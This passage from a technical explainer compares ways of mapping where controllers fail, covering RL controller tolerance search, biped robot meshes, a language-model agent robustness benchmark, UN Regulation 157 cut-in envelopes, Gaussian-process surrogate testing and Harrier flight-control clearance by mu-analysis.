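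*RoboTwin-Phys* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, takes the opposite approach and can vary several of its 13 physical attributes in the same episode. This covers combinations of attributes but does not produce a map of the operating envelope. The two methods below keep more information about where a policy fails without running a full grid.

### Searching for the nearest failure

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest parameter change that makes a trained controller fail. They argue that small deviations deserve attention first because they are the most likely to occur in practice.

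They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "the car always stays between the walls and below the speed limit". Each run then gets a margin like the one defined earlier, which is negative if the run violates the requirement. The controller must pass from every starting state, so one bad run is enough to make a condition a failure. The search has two layers:

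1. The upper layer proposes several deviations from the nominal parameters.
2. For each deviation, the lower layer runs up to 100 simulations and looks for the one with the smallest margin.
3. The upper layer scores each deviation by that margin and by its distance from nominal.
4. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES shifts the next proposals towards those that scored best, and the cycle repeats until it has tried 100 deviations.

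The margins sometimes differ too little to guide the upper layer. In one case, two deviations for a simulated car were almost equally far from nominal and had margins of 0.130 and 0.125. A variant of the search therefore also compares each deviation's worst run with the worst run under nominal conditions. The similarity was 0.900 for the first deviation and 0.995 for the second, which suggests that the controller was already behaving differently under the first. The search then favours the direction of the first deviation.

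For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran existing tools with the same limit of 10,000 simulations, using a single search that combined margin and distance into one score. The table lists the distance, measured in scaled parameters, to the nearest failure each method found in three attempts.

| System | Parameters varied | Single search | Two layers | Two layers, comparing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
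| Cart-pole | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, push force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | force, speed response, steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | speed response, steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | vehicle mass, leading car's lowest and highest acceleration | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
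| Water tank | inflow, outflow | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The project's web page, *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024), describes the deviations as steering, friction and sensor noise. Of these, the paper lists only steering as a parameter for its test systems.

To display the results, Zhang and colleagues also divided the parameter space into a 20 by 20 grid and ran a search in every cell. At 100 simulations per cell, one map would take 40,000 simulations, four times the budget of the search. An equally fine grid over all four cart-pole parameters would take 16 million.

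The distances in the table are upper limits on the distance to the nearest failure, because the search may have missed a closer one. For the cruise control, the variant that compares runs stopped at 0.138, although the plain version found a failure at 0.110. An engineer who had run only the variant would have overestimated how much deviation the controller tolerates. The distances also depend on how the researchers scaled each parameter, so we can't conclude from them that the lander is thirteen times as fragile as the cart-pole. Worst-case search has the same limitation when engineers use it to clear flight control laws.

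### A mesh of the states a walking robot reaches

In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) studied how long a simulated two-legged robot can walk under repeated pushes before it falls. They describe the five-link robot's posture and motion with 13 numbers, 12 of them independent. A grid with ten levels for each of the 12 would have a trillion points. Their mesh has fewer than 30,000 because it includes only states that the robot reaches.

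They record the robot's state each time its left foot lands. Starting from one such state, they simulate the next stride five times, once without a push and once with each of four different pushes. If a resulting state is farther than a set threshold from every state already in the mesh, they add it. Otherwise they treat it as the nearest state in the mesh. They count all falls as a single "fallen" state. They repeat this for every added state until no new ones appear.

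The mesh stays small because a working controller keeps pulling the robot back into similar postures. Talele and Byl measured how the number of states in the mesh changed with the threshold. If the states filled all 12 dimensions, halving the threshold would multiply their number by about 4,000. The measured growth implies a factor of about 19 for a policy trained without pushes, as if the states filled only 4.2 dimensions, and about 10 for a policy trained with pushes, or 3.25 dimensions.

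At the same threshold, the first policy's mesh had 28,757 states and the second's had 857. With a 60 per cent chance of a push in each stride, a robot using the first policy fell after 32 steps on average, and one using the second fell after 10,467. The test pushes were as strong as those in the second policy's training, so its result reflects familiar conditions.

Once the mesh exists, Talele and Byl can change how often each push occurs and recalculate the time to a fall without running new simulations. Lowering the chance of a push to 20 per cent raised the first robot's average to 117 steps. For the second robot, they built a larger mesh with 20 kinds of push. In the calculation, the robot never fell when it received only two kinds of 600-newton forward push, or only two kinds of 600-newton backward push. When all four were mixed, with the same overall frequency of pushes, it fell after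 32,260 steps on average. Testing each direction separately would have missed these falls. Because the mesh treats nearby states as identical, the calculation doesn't prove that the robot would never fall when pushed in only one direction.

The method saves work on the robot's states but not on environment parameters. Both meshes use a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the same body mass. Talele and Byl would have to build ten meshes to sweep friction at ten levels.

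### Language-model agents

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same kind of sweep to agents built on language models, which call software tools to carry out tasks such as booking a flight. It crosses three levels of rewording in the task description (ε) with two levels of tool failure (λ). Each of the six combinations covers 20 tasks, two agent designs and two repeats, which makes 480 runs per model. The paper tests two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and adds 320 runs on individual kinds of tool failure, for a total of 1,280. A run passes if the final state of the system is right, for example if the booking exists under the correct name.

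With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pass rate fell from 96.9 per cent (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1 per cent (141 of 160) with the strongest rewording. At that level, the simpler agent design, ReAct, passed 90.0 per cent of its runs, and Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, passed 86.3 per cent. Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust, but the gap is three runs out of 80.

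He also reports that tool failures lowered the pass rate by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion. Rewording lowered it by exactly the same amounts, so he may have reported one effect twice. These pass rates pool the runs with and without tool failures, so we can't tell from them whether rewording does more harm when the tools are also failing. Finding that out would be the main reason to cross the two factors.

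The axes are a deeper problem. Friction has a physical scale, so a coefficient of 0.5 means the same on any road, and 0.55 represents a level of friction between 0.5 and 0.6. Gupta's ε is a sum of weights for the kinds of rewording applied, such as synonyms, a changed order or irrelevant details. Its meaning shifts even within the paper, because the definition reserves paraphrasing for ε = 0.3 but the experiments include it at 0.2. Tool failure is closer to a physical quantity, since λ = 0.2 means roughly 15 to 20 per cent of calls fail. But a timeout that a retry fixes counts the same as a changed data format that no retry can fix.

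Without a scale, the distance between two test conditions has no fixed meaning, so we can't use the Lipschitz argument to infer from one pass that nearby conditions would also pass. There is also no obvious way to refine the grid between synonyms and paraphrases. Operators have no instrument for measuring the ε of a customer's request, as they do for measuring the wind before letting a helicopter land.

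## Motorway cut-ins: a legal envelope and a statistical estimate of the boundary

A car changing lanes too closely in front of another can be described entirely by distances and speeds, so regulators can draw an envelope for this manoeuvre and give it legal weight. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle within its motorway lane without the driver's help. Annex 3 of the text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes hard. Simulations of many versions of each emergency use a model of a competent and careful human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. The automated vehicle must avoid any collision that the modelled driver would avoid.

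The annex lists these parameters for a cut-in:

- the speeds of the automated vehicle and the other car;
- the gap between them along the road;
- the sideways distance between them;
- the other car's lateral speed as it changes lanes.

Engineers can add others, such as road friction, curvature and lighting.

The original regulation, as reproduced by Lexploria, has explicit rules for some cut-ins. In conditions those rules don't cover, the vehicle must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. The annex is guidance to help engineers judge what that standard requires.

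### The careful driver as a formula

The first of the annex's two driver models only brakes and never steers. Its reaction to a cut-in has four stages:

1. The other car drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as ordinary wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk. It counts as a danger if the vehicles would collide within 2 seconds at their present speeds.
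3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the vehicle starts to slow down.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², on a road with a friction coefficient of 1.0.

The annex shows the results as charts for automated vehicles travelling at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h. We can calculate a similar chart from these values. Take an automated vehicle at 60 km/h, lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide, so that the sides of the two cars start 1.6 metres apart. The other car keeps its forward speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. Write v for the closing speed in m/s and a for the full braking of 7.6 m/s². From the moment the drift passes 0.375 metres until the two speeds match, the vehicle gains on the other car by

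1.75·v − 0.06·a + (v − 0.3·a)²/(2·a) metres.

If the other car is travelling at 30 km/h, the closing speed is also 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, and the formula gives 16.5 metres. At a lateral speed of 1 m/s, the other car takes 1.225 seconds to get from the 0.375-metre mark to the vehicle's path. The vehicle gains 10.2 metres in that time, and its brakes have only just begun to act. It will gain another 6.3 metres, so the gap must be at least that long when the other car enters its path. A collision is therefore preventable, and counts against the automated vehicle, if the cut-in is at 7 metres but not if it is at 6 metres. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to avoid some collisions that a human could not.

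The same calculation gives the shortest preventable gap for other combinations:

| Closing speed before braking | Lateral speed 0.5 m/s | Lateral speed 1.0 m/s | Lateral speed 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0 m | 3.2 m | 5.4 m |
| 30 km/h | under 0.1 m | 6.3 m | 9.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 0.8 m | 10.5 m | 15.1 m |

The slow cut-ins are nearly harmless because the driver has been braking for 1.3 seconds when the other car arrives. The figures in the last column are slightly too high, since the annex allows braking of up to 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

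The parameters interact strongly. With a gap of 8 metres, the driver copes with a closing speed of 30 km/h at a lateral speed of 1 m/s, but not if either speed rises to the next value in the table. The two forward speeds affect the calculation only through their difference, so one parameter is unnecessary. A grid that varies both speeds would repeat many of its results.

The annex's second driver model brakes earlier but less hard than the first. It compares the gap with safe distances calculated from both speeds, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². With the vehicle at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, it requires gentle braking once the gap falls below about 46 metres, while the first model classifies the cut-in as dangerous only when the gap is under 17 metres. The two models can therefore give different results for whether a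 collision was preventable, so the legal envelope depends on which one the engineer uses.

Ten levels for each of the two speeds, the gap and the lateral speed make 10,000 grid points, and a laptop can calculate the formula at all of them in well under a second. But the formula describes the human driver, and finding out whether an automated vehicle does as well requires running its software at each point. In simulation, that takes the 28 hours calculated earlier for four parameters. On a test track, at 15 minutes per run, it would take more than 100 days of continuous driving. The regulation doesn't require such a sweep. Under its rules, the manufacturer documents its own safety case, and the approval authority checks it with "targeted spot checks and tests".

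### The rule in 2026 and its successor

Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties and amendments as recent as January 2026. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the new rules as the first global regulations of their kind. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, isn't law yet. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. A UNECE official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

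The two regulations are meant to coexist. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation from No. 157.

The new regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that standard. They could use a reference driver, as in No. 157, or an approach based on the vehicle's behaviour. If regulators accept this, two manufacturers could draw different boundaries for the same cut-in, and comparing their envelopes would require knowing how each defined the careful driver.

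### A surrogate model in place of the grid

The driver formula can save some runs, because an engineer checking compliance can skip the conditions it marks as unpreventable. Within the rest, a surrogate model can replace most of the grid. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which gives two numbers for every untested condition x:

- the mean μ(x), which is the predicted score;
- the standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain that prediction is.

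A Gaussian process treats the scores at any set of conditions as draws from a joint normal distribution. A function called the *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the scores at two conditions. It is large for conditions that are close together and shrinks as they move apart. Let y be the list of scores measured so far, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested conditions, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each tested condition. If repeated runs give identical results and the expected score before any run is zero, then

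μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores. The uncertainty is zero at a tested condition and grows with distance from it.

The model can then choose its own next run:

1. Run the policy at a few scattered conditions and fit the Gaussian process to the scores.
2. Find the condition where the outcome is most in doubt.
3. Run the policy there.
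4. Add the result, refit, and repeat from step 2 until the budget is spent.

A common rule for step 2 chooses the x with the largest value of

1.96·σ(x) − |μ(x) − γ|,

where γ is the score needed to pass. The first term is half the width of the 95 per cent interval around the prediction, and the second is the predicted distance from the threshold. If the result is positive, the interval includes both passes and failures. The rule favours conditions that are near the predicted boundary, poorly explored, or both.

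Here is one step for the cut-in at a closing speed of 30 km/h and a lateral speed of 1 m/s. Only the gap varies, from 2 to 12 metres. Suppose the automated vehicle needs exactly the 6.3 metres that the careful driver needs, but the engineer doesn't know this. The score is the distance left over, negative if the vehicle needed more than it had, and the threshold is zero. Runs at both ends of the range score −4.3 and +5.7. With the kernel 25·exp(−(x − x′)²/50), which assumes that scores typically vary by about 5 metres and change gradually over gaps of about 5 metres, the model predicts:

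| Gap | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a pass | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | −2.5 | 2.1 | 12% | 1.7 |
| 7.0 m | 0.7 | 3.0 | 60% | 5.1 |
| 9.5 m | 4.0 | 2.1 | 97% | 0.2 |

The engineer runs the vehicle at 7 metres, where it scores 0.7. After refitting, the rule is highest at about 6.5 metres, so the fourth run is within 0.2 metres of the true limit. A grid with one-metre steps would take eleven runs and narrow the limit only to between 6 and 7 metres.

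The example is an easy case for the method, because the true score is a straight line and there is only one boundary. The method saves runs because each run informs the prediction at every gap, and no runs go to places where the outcome already seems clear. An engineer can also follow the boundary by fixed rules without fitting a model, as in the J-turn study described later.

### Flight control: noisy results and costly failures

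In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen (2018) developed such loops for control systems where an exhaustive search is impractical. His test cases included an adaptive controller that adjusts itself in flight, an autopilot that controls an aircraft's roll and heading, and a team of aircraft dividing the work of fighting a forest fire. For one version of the adaptive controller, he fitted a Gaussian process to 50 simulations and let the loop choose more until it had 350 in total. He compared the loop's misclassification errors with those of other ways of choosing runs, and counted how often predictions made with 95 per cent confidence were wrong. The second check matters because a surrogate's predictions are of little use for clearing an envelope if its stated confidence is unreliable.

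When a run reported only a pass or a fail, Quindlen used a different model, a *support vector machine*, which draws a dividing surface between the passing and failing points. It can work without scores, but then it can't learn from how much each run passed or failed by.

Random disturbances create a further difficulty. If the aircraft fails half its flights by chance at some wind speed, a loop that selects runs with the most uncertain outcome will keep returning there, although a thousand more flights would only confirm that the chance is one half. Quindlen's loop for noisy systems therefore selects runs where its estimate of the probability of a pass is uncertain. Each flight at that wind speed reduces this uncertainty, so the loop moves on.

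Tests run close to the boundary also fail often. Failures are harmless in simulation, but in a flight test they can destroy the aircraft. For physical experiments, Quindlen developed a loop that starts from a simulator's predictions and chooses tests to limit the number of failures. This method is safer but yields somewhat less information, much as when the helicopter crews advance in small steps.

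### Self-driving: five parameters and a thousand runs

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well a Gaussian process maps an envelope. They tested a self-driving motion planner, the software that decides the vehicle's path, in ten simulated traffic scenarios, including merging traffic, a braking car ahead and several kinds of cut-in. Every scenario had five parameters, and the planner passed a run if it stayed at least 1 metre from every other vehicle.

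Their method, GUARD, makes 200 runs spread over the parameter space and then 800 more, chosen by the rule above with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.96. The lower weight keeps these later runs closer to the predicted boundary. GUARD gives every parameter its own kernel and re-estimates the kernel settings every 50 runs, because varying one parameter across its full range may matter far more than doing the same with another. Removing this step and the scaling of the parameters to a common range made the method useless.

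GUARD divides the parameter space into pass, failure and unknown regions. In the main comparison, it marks a condition as a pass or a failure if the model gives that outcome a probability of at least 70 per cent, and as unknown otherwise. With these settings, after the two starting runs in the cut-in example, GUARD would already mark a gap of 4.5 metres as a failure and 9.5 metres as a pass, and leave 7 metres unknown.

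The comparison grid had four levels per parameter, or 1,024 points, so the same budget covered nearly all of it. Tu and colleagues also tried designs that include every combination of levels for each pair or each triple of parameters. HiddenGems, another method they compared, first divides the space into cells, with six levels per parameter, and then uses a similar search along the boundary.

| Method | Share of the space marked pass or fail | Share of the failure region found | Share of the marked passes that really fail |
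|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| All pairs | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| All triples | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD found more than twice as much of the failure region as the grid did with the same number of runs. When Tu and colleagues held some of the parameters fixed, the grid and the other competing methods did well with one or two parameters varying, because the available runs covered enough levels to make the cells small. They fell behind as the number of varying parameters rose to five.

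However, about one in 17 declared passes is really a failure, so the envelope is too unreliable for clearing a vehicle to drive. Based on the averages, GUARD marked roughly a quarter of the failure region as safe and left another sixth undecided. A threshold stricter than 70 per cent reduces the errors but leaves more of the space undecided. The envelope is more useful during development, when engineers want to find weaknesses. For example, Tu and colleagues compared the planner with a more aggressive version and found conditions where only the aggressive one failed, including a lane change that ended in a collision with merging traffic.

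The accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers obtained the true answers. To avoid running the simulator for every repeated trial, they evaluated each scenario once on a fine grid and interpolated between the points. Any failure region that fits between grid points is missing from these reference answers, so a method that overlooks it is not penalised. Interpolation also smooths the scores, which suits a Gaussian process. The real planner's results may be less smooth, and GUARD may then be less accurate than in the table.

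### Confident and wrong

In a Gaussian process, the kernel plays the role of the Lipschitz constant L, but its settings are estimated from the runs made so far. If those runs all come from places where the score changes slowly, the model will predict that the score changes slowly everywhere.

In the cut-in example, the model predicts after the third run that the score at a gap of 9.5 metres will be 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.67. This gives a failure there a probability of about two in a billion. But the software might lose track of the other car at gaps between 9 and 10 metres, perhaps because the car is passing between two sensors' fields of view, and the vehicle would then brake too late. The engineer wouldn't test there and would miss the failure, because the selection rule has a value of −2.6 at 9.5 metres, compared with about 0.4 at 6.5 metres. Later runs near 6.5 metres would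 reduce the model's uncertainty at 9.5 metres even further, but they would provide no evidence about the sensors.

Scattered runs are the main protection against missing an isolated failure region, but in five dimensions a budget of 200 doesn't provide much. An isolated region that spans a fifth of every parameter's range fills only 0.032 per cent of the space, so 200 scattered runs have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting it, compared with about 33 per cent for the grid of 1,024 points. An engineer who expects one connected failure region should therefore place most runs near its boundary, but one who fears isolated failures should keep more of the budget for runs chosen without the model's predictions.

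A search for the worst score can also miss failure regions. Tu and colleagues replaced their selection rule with three that target severe failures and got nearly the same accuracy, probably because the failure regions were small and even the severe failures lay close to a boundary. All these rules depend on the same fitted model, so changing the rule does little to help find a region the model gives no reason to suspect.

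*Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for the Investigation of Critical Scenarios* divides the scenario space into regions and fits the model separately in each. This helps if scores change slowly in one region and quickly in another, because a single kernel would fit at least one of them poorly. But an engineer still needs runs in a region to learn that scores change differently there. The paper also offers two ways to select runs, one for locating a threshold precisely and one for covering the whole space.

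Some of the quantities in Regulation No. 157 don't fit the method in its basic form. Tu and colleagues left out discrete parameters, such as the number of lanes or the type of vehicle, and assumed that one score decides whether a run passes. An engineer could fit six models to cover three road types and two kinds of vehicle, but each model would need its own runs, so the number of runs would again multiply with each added parameter, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

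Adding continuous parameters thins out the data too. Suppose a run is informative about conditions within a fifth of the range on either side of it, for every parameter. If 1,000 runs are spread evenly, about 160 are informative about a condition in the middle of the space with two parameters, ten with five, and fewer than one with eight. With so few runs nearby, the prediction at a typical condition would rest mostly on the assumptions built into the kernel.

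The problem is less severe if some parameters hardly matter, because the fitting procedure can detect this and treat runs that differ only in those parameters as near neighbours. An engineer can also remove a dimension before making any runs, as in the cut-in calculation, by using the closing speed instead of the two forward speeds. Separate kernels for the two speeds wouldn't reveal this simplification, since each speed matters when the other is fixed.

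A Gaussian process becomes harder to fit as the number of runs grows. It compares every run with every other, so 100,000 runs need a table of ten billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes, and the time for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of runs. HiddenGems ran into a different limit because it evaluates its model at every cell of the grid before choosing a run. With its original 33 levels per parameter, the grid has 1,089 cells for two parameters but 39 million for five. Tu and colleagues had to reduce the grid to six levels per parameter, which partly explains the method's poor result in their table. Bayesian neural networks, which also estimate their uncertainty, can use much more data and fit more complicated scenarios, but their predictions tend to be less reliable than those of a Gaussian process.

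## The Harrier flight control law: five uncertain parameters and their corners

Many modern fighter aircraft are naturally unstable and can fly only because a control law continuously corrects their motion. Before the first flight with a new control law, the manufacturer has to show the authorities where the aircraft will be safe, a step called *flight clearance*. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) gives the key question as "In which region of the flight envelope is the aircraft safe to fly?" The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack in which the designers intend the aircraft to fly. Clearance narrows it to the part where the control law meets the acceptance criteria.

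A pilot can read the speed and altitude from the instruments and stay out of any part of the flight envelope that the engineers haven't cleared. But nobody on board can measure other parameters, such as the aerodynamic coefficients. Wind tunnel tests give these only to within some tolerance, and the true values can differ between two aircraft of the same type. So the engineers clear a flight condition only if the aircraft is safe there at every combination of the uncertain values.

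In the early 2000s, European manufacturers laid a grid over the flight envelope and, at each grid point, tested only the combinations of the lowest and highest values of the uncertain parameters. These combinations are the corners of a box with one axis per parameter. A box with d axes has 2^d corners, so five parameters give 32. At seven flight conditions that makes 224 tests for each criterion, compared with 700,000 for a grid with ten levels per parameter. Each added parameter doubles the number of tests, to 1,792 with eight parameters and 7.3 million with 20. Engineers also have to repeat the work for different weapons and fuel tanks under the wings, and for failures that make the aircraft switch to a backup control law.

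Testing the corners is enough if raising any one parameter always moves the safety margin in the same direction, whatever the other values are. From any point in the box, we can move each parameter in turn to whichever limit gives the smaller margin, and we reach a corner at least as bad as the starting point. In the braking example, less friction, a shorter gap and a slower reaction always reduce the margin, so one test with all three at their worst covers the whole box. Engineers who don't know the directions in advance have to test every corner.

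The method can fail if the margin dips somewhere inside a range. The continuity argument from the first section does little to rule this out, because the centre of a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 is 1.1 units from every corner.

### The aircraft and its stability margins

Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen (2003), in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, checked whether the worst case really is at a corner. The VAAC Harrier was a research version of the British jump jet, which can hover on its engine's thrust. They analysed a simulation model of it at seven flight conditions between 200 knots and the hover, all in level flight at 200 feet. They looked only at its pitching motion and varied the five uncertain parameters that matter most for it:

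- the moment of inertia in pitch, from 56,887 to 69,529 kg m²;
- the position of the centre of gravity, over a distance of about 10 per cent of the wing's mean chord;
- the pitching moment from the tailplane, by 20 per cent either way;
- the damping of the pitching motion, by 20 per cent either way;
- the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, by 20 per cent either way.

They rescaled every range to run from −1 to 1.

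The main criterion was the *stability margin*. A control law measures the aircraft's pitching motion and moves the tailplane to oppose it. If the correction is too strong or too late, it adds to the next swing instead of damping it, and the oscillation grows. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the strength of the correction could change before this happens. The *phase margin* is the extra delay the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is one full oscillation.

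With every parameter at its nominal value, the Harrier's loop had to tolerate a change in strength by a factor of two (6 decibels) or a delay of 35 degrees, about a tenth of an oscillation. With the uncertain parameters at other values, it only had to tolerate a factor of about 1.7 (4.5 decibels). Engineers plot the loop's strength against its phase at many frequencies, and the curve must not enter an exclusion zone drawn around the point of instability. Selier and colleagues point out that the zone's borders come from practical experience, so a small violation doesn't automatically lead to a flight restriction.

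The second criterion limited how quickly the aircraft's natural motions could grow. Each motion has an *eigenvalue*, a number whose real part is the motion's growth rate. A negative rate means the motion dies away. The criterion allowed slow growth because the pilot can correct it.

### Mu-analysis, step by step

Bates and colleagues compared the corner test, which checks a list of points, with *mu-analysis*, a method for finding how far the parameters can move from their nominal values before the requirement fails. Mu-analysis is named after the Greek letter μ, the symbol for the structured singular value.

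1. Pull the uncertainties out of the model. Wherever an uncertain parameter appears, the engineer adds an extra output and an extra input and connects them through the unknown deviation δ. What remains is a model M that contains only known numbers.
2. Turn the stability margin into one more uncertainty. Bates and colleagues replaced the exclusion zone with an ellipse. The loop's curve avoids the ellipse exactly when the aircraft stays stable under every fictitious error of a certain size in the loop's strength and timing.
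3. Collect all the deviations in a matrix Δ. At a given frequency, the aircraft is on the edge of instability if det(I − MΔ) = 0.
4. Find the smallest Δ that satisfies this equation. For the physical parameters, the size of Δ is the largest of the scaled deviations. The value of μ is 1 divided by that size.
5. Repeat this over the relevant frequencies and take the largest μ.

If the largest μ is below 1, no combination in the box breaks the requirement. If it is above 1, at least one does.

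A made-up aircraft with one uncertain parameter, δ, shows how a corner test can fail. Suppose δ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and a disturbance x grows at the rate −0.2 + δ − δ². The rate is −2.2 at δ = −1 and −0.2 at both δ = 1 and the nominal value, δ = 0, so the disturbance dies away at all three points. But at δ = 0.5 the rate is +0.05, and the aircraft is unstable.

For mu-analysis, we write w₂ = δ·x and w₁ = δ·(x − w₂), which leaves a model without unknowns, in which x changes at the rate −0.2·x + w₁. On the edge of instability x stops changing, so x = 5·w₁. The two quantities that δ multiplies are then x − w₂ = 5·w₁ − w₂ and x = 5·w₁. The matrix M therefore has the rows (5, −1) and (5, 0), and

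det(I − MΔ) = 1 − 5δ + 5δ².

This is zero at δ = 0.276 and δ = 0.724. The smaller value gives μ = 1/0.276 = 3.6, which is far above 1. The aircraft becomes unstable when the parameter has moved only 28 per cent of the way to its limit.

### What the corner test missed

On the eigenvalue criterion, the two methods nearly agreed, and the Harrier passed at all seven flight conditions. At 200 knots, every parameter in the worst case from mu-analysis was within about 0.03 of its value at the worst corner. This small difference changed whether a slow pitching oscillation was stable. The oscillation died away at 0.000085 per second at the worst corner but grew at 0.000078 per second in the mu-analysis case. At that rate it takes about two and a half hours to double, so the growth has no practical importance.

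The stability margins gave a different picture. At 110, 90 and 60 knots, the worst case was not at a corner. Bates and colleagues give these values for 110 knots:

| Parameter | Worst corner | Worst case from mu-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch damping | 1 | 0.9845 |
| Pitching moment with angle of attack | 1 | 0.9976 |
| Pitching moment from the tailplane | 1 | 1 |
| Moment of inertia | −1 | 0.0931 |
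| Centre of gravity | 1 | 0.1438 |

The aerodynamic coefficients are at or near the corner values, but the inertia and the centre of gravity are close to the middle of their ranges. With these values, the loop's curve came closer to the exclusion zone than it did at any of the 32 corners.

Bates and colleagues calculated how strongly μ responds to each of the five parameters. The centre of gravity ranked second and the inertia third. Their values in the worst case matter because moving them from the corner to the middle changes the margin.

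The corner test was too optimistic, since the worst-case curve was closer to the exclusion zone than the corners indicated. But Bates and colleagues mention no violation that would mean the test had passed an aircraft that should have failed. One counterexample refutes the assumption that the worst case is always at a corner, but three flight conditions out of seven, for one control law and one axis of motion, are too few to estimate how often the assumption fails on other aircraft.

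At 110 knots, also testing the middle of each range would probably have revealed most of the difference, because the combination (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) is very close to the worst case in the table. Testing three levels per parameter takes 243 tests at each flight condition instead of 32, and with eight parameters it takes 6,561 instead of 256.

A further comparison is less convincing. For simultaneous errors in several control loops at 90 knots, the corner test gave a phase margin of 41.2 degrees and mu-analysis gave 37.9. The corner test can easily miss the worst combination because it applies the same error to every loop and checks only a few points on the edge of the exclusion zone. But mu-analysis also used the ellipse, which is slightly larger than the original zone. When Bates and colleagues ran mu-analysis with both shapes at 150 knots, the change of shape alone lowered the phase margin from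 44.8 to 41.2 degrees. The shape could therefore account for the whole gap at 90 knots.

Mu-analysis was also faster than the corner test once there were more than eight uncertain parameters. With up to 15 parameters, both methods finished within about 160 seconds, because a stability calculation on a linear model is much faster than a flight simulation. The time saved matters when engineers repeat the calculation for hundreds of flight conditions and configurations, or analyse uncertainties in pitch, roll and yaw together.

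### Why engineers work with bounds on μ

The smallest Δ was easy to find in the example with one parameter. For larger problems, Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that calculating μ exactly is *NP-hard*. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also provide fast methods for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most mathematicians believe that no such method exists.

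The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, finding the highest value of a quadratic function over a box when the function may have many separate peaks. Braatz and colleagues rewrote it as a μ problem, with the function's variables as the uncertain parameters and its value as the requirement. The μ problem takes fewer than four times as many numbers to describe, so anyone who could calculate μ quickly could also solve the quadratic problem quickly. The result also holds for the mixture used on the Harrier, where physical parameters appear together with fictitious errors in the loop. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extends it to problems that contain only fictitious errors.

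So replacing a grid with a cleverer exact method is unlikely to prevent the explosion in computing time. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and Braatz and colleagues expected that algorithms could approximate μ well for typical problems.

Such algorithms calculate two bounds. If the upper bound is below 1, the whole box is safe. The lower bound comes with an actual combination of parameter values, so if it is above 1, the engineer has found a failure. If 1 lies between the bounds, the engineer can't tell from them whether the whole box is safe. If the lower bound is too low, the combination the software returns as the worst case may also be far from the true one.

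*µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (2004), by Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, reports that this happened on the Harrier. In one analysis, the peaks of the two bounds were 0.215 apart. The team reduced the gap to 0.090 with an optimiser that started from the standard software's answer and looked for a smaller Δ. Starting the optimiser from random guesses brought little improvement.

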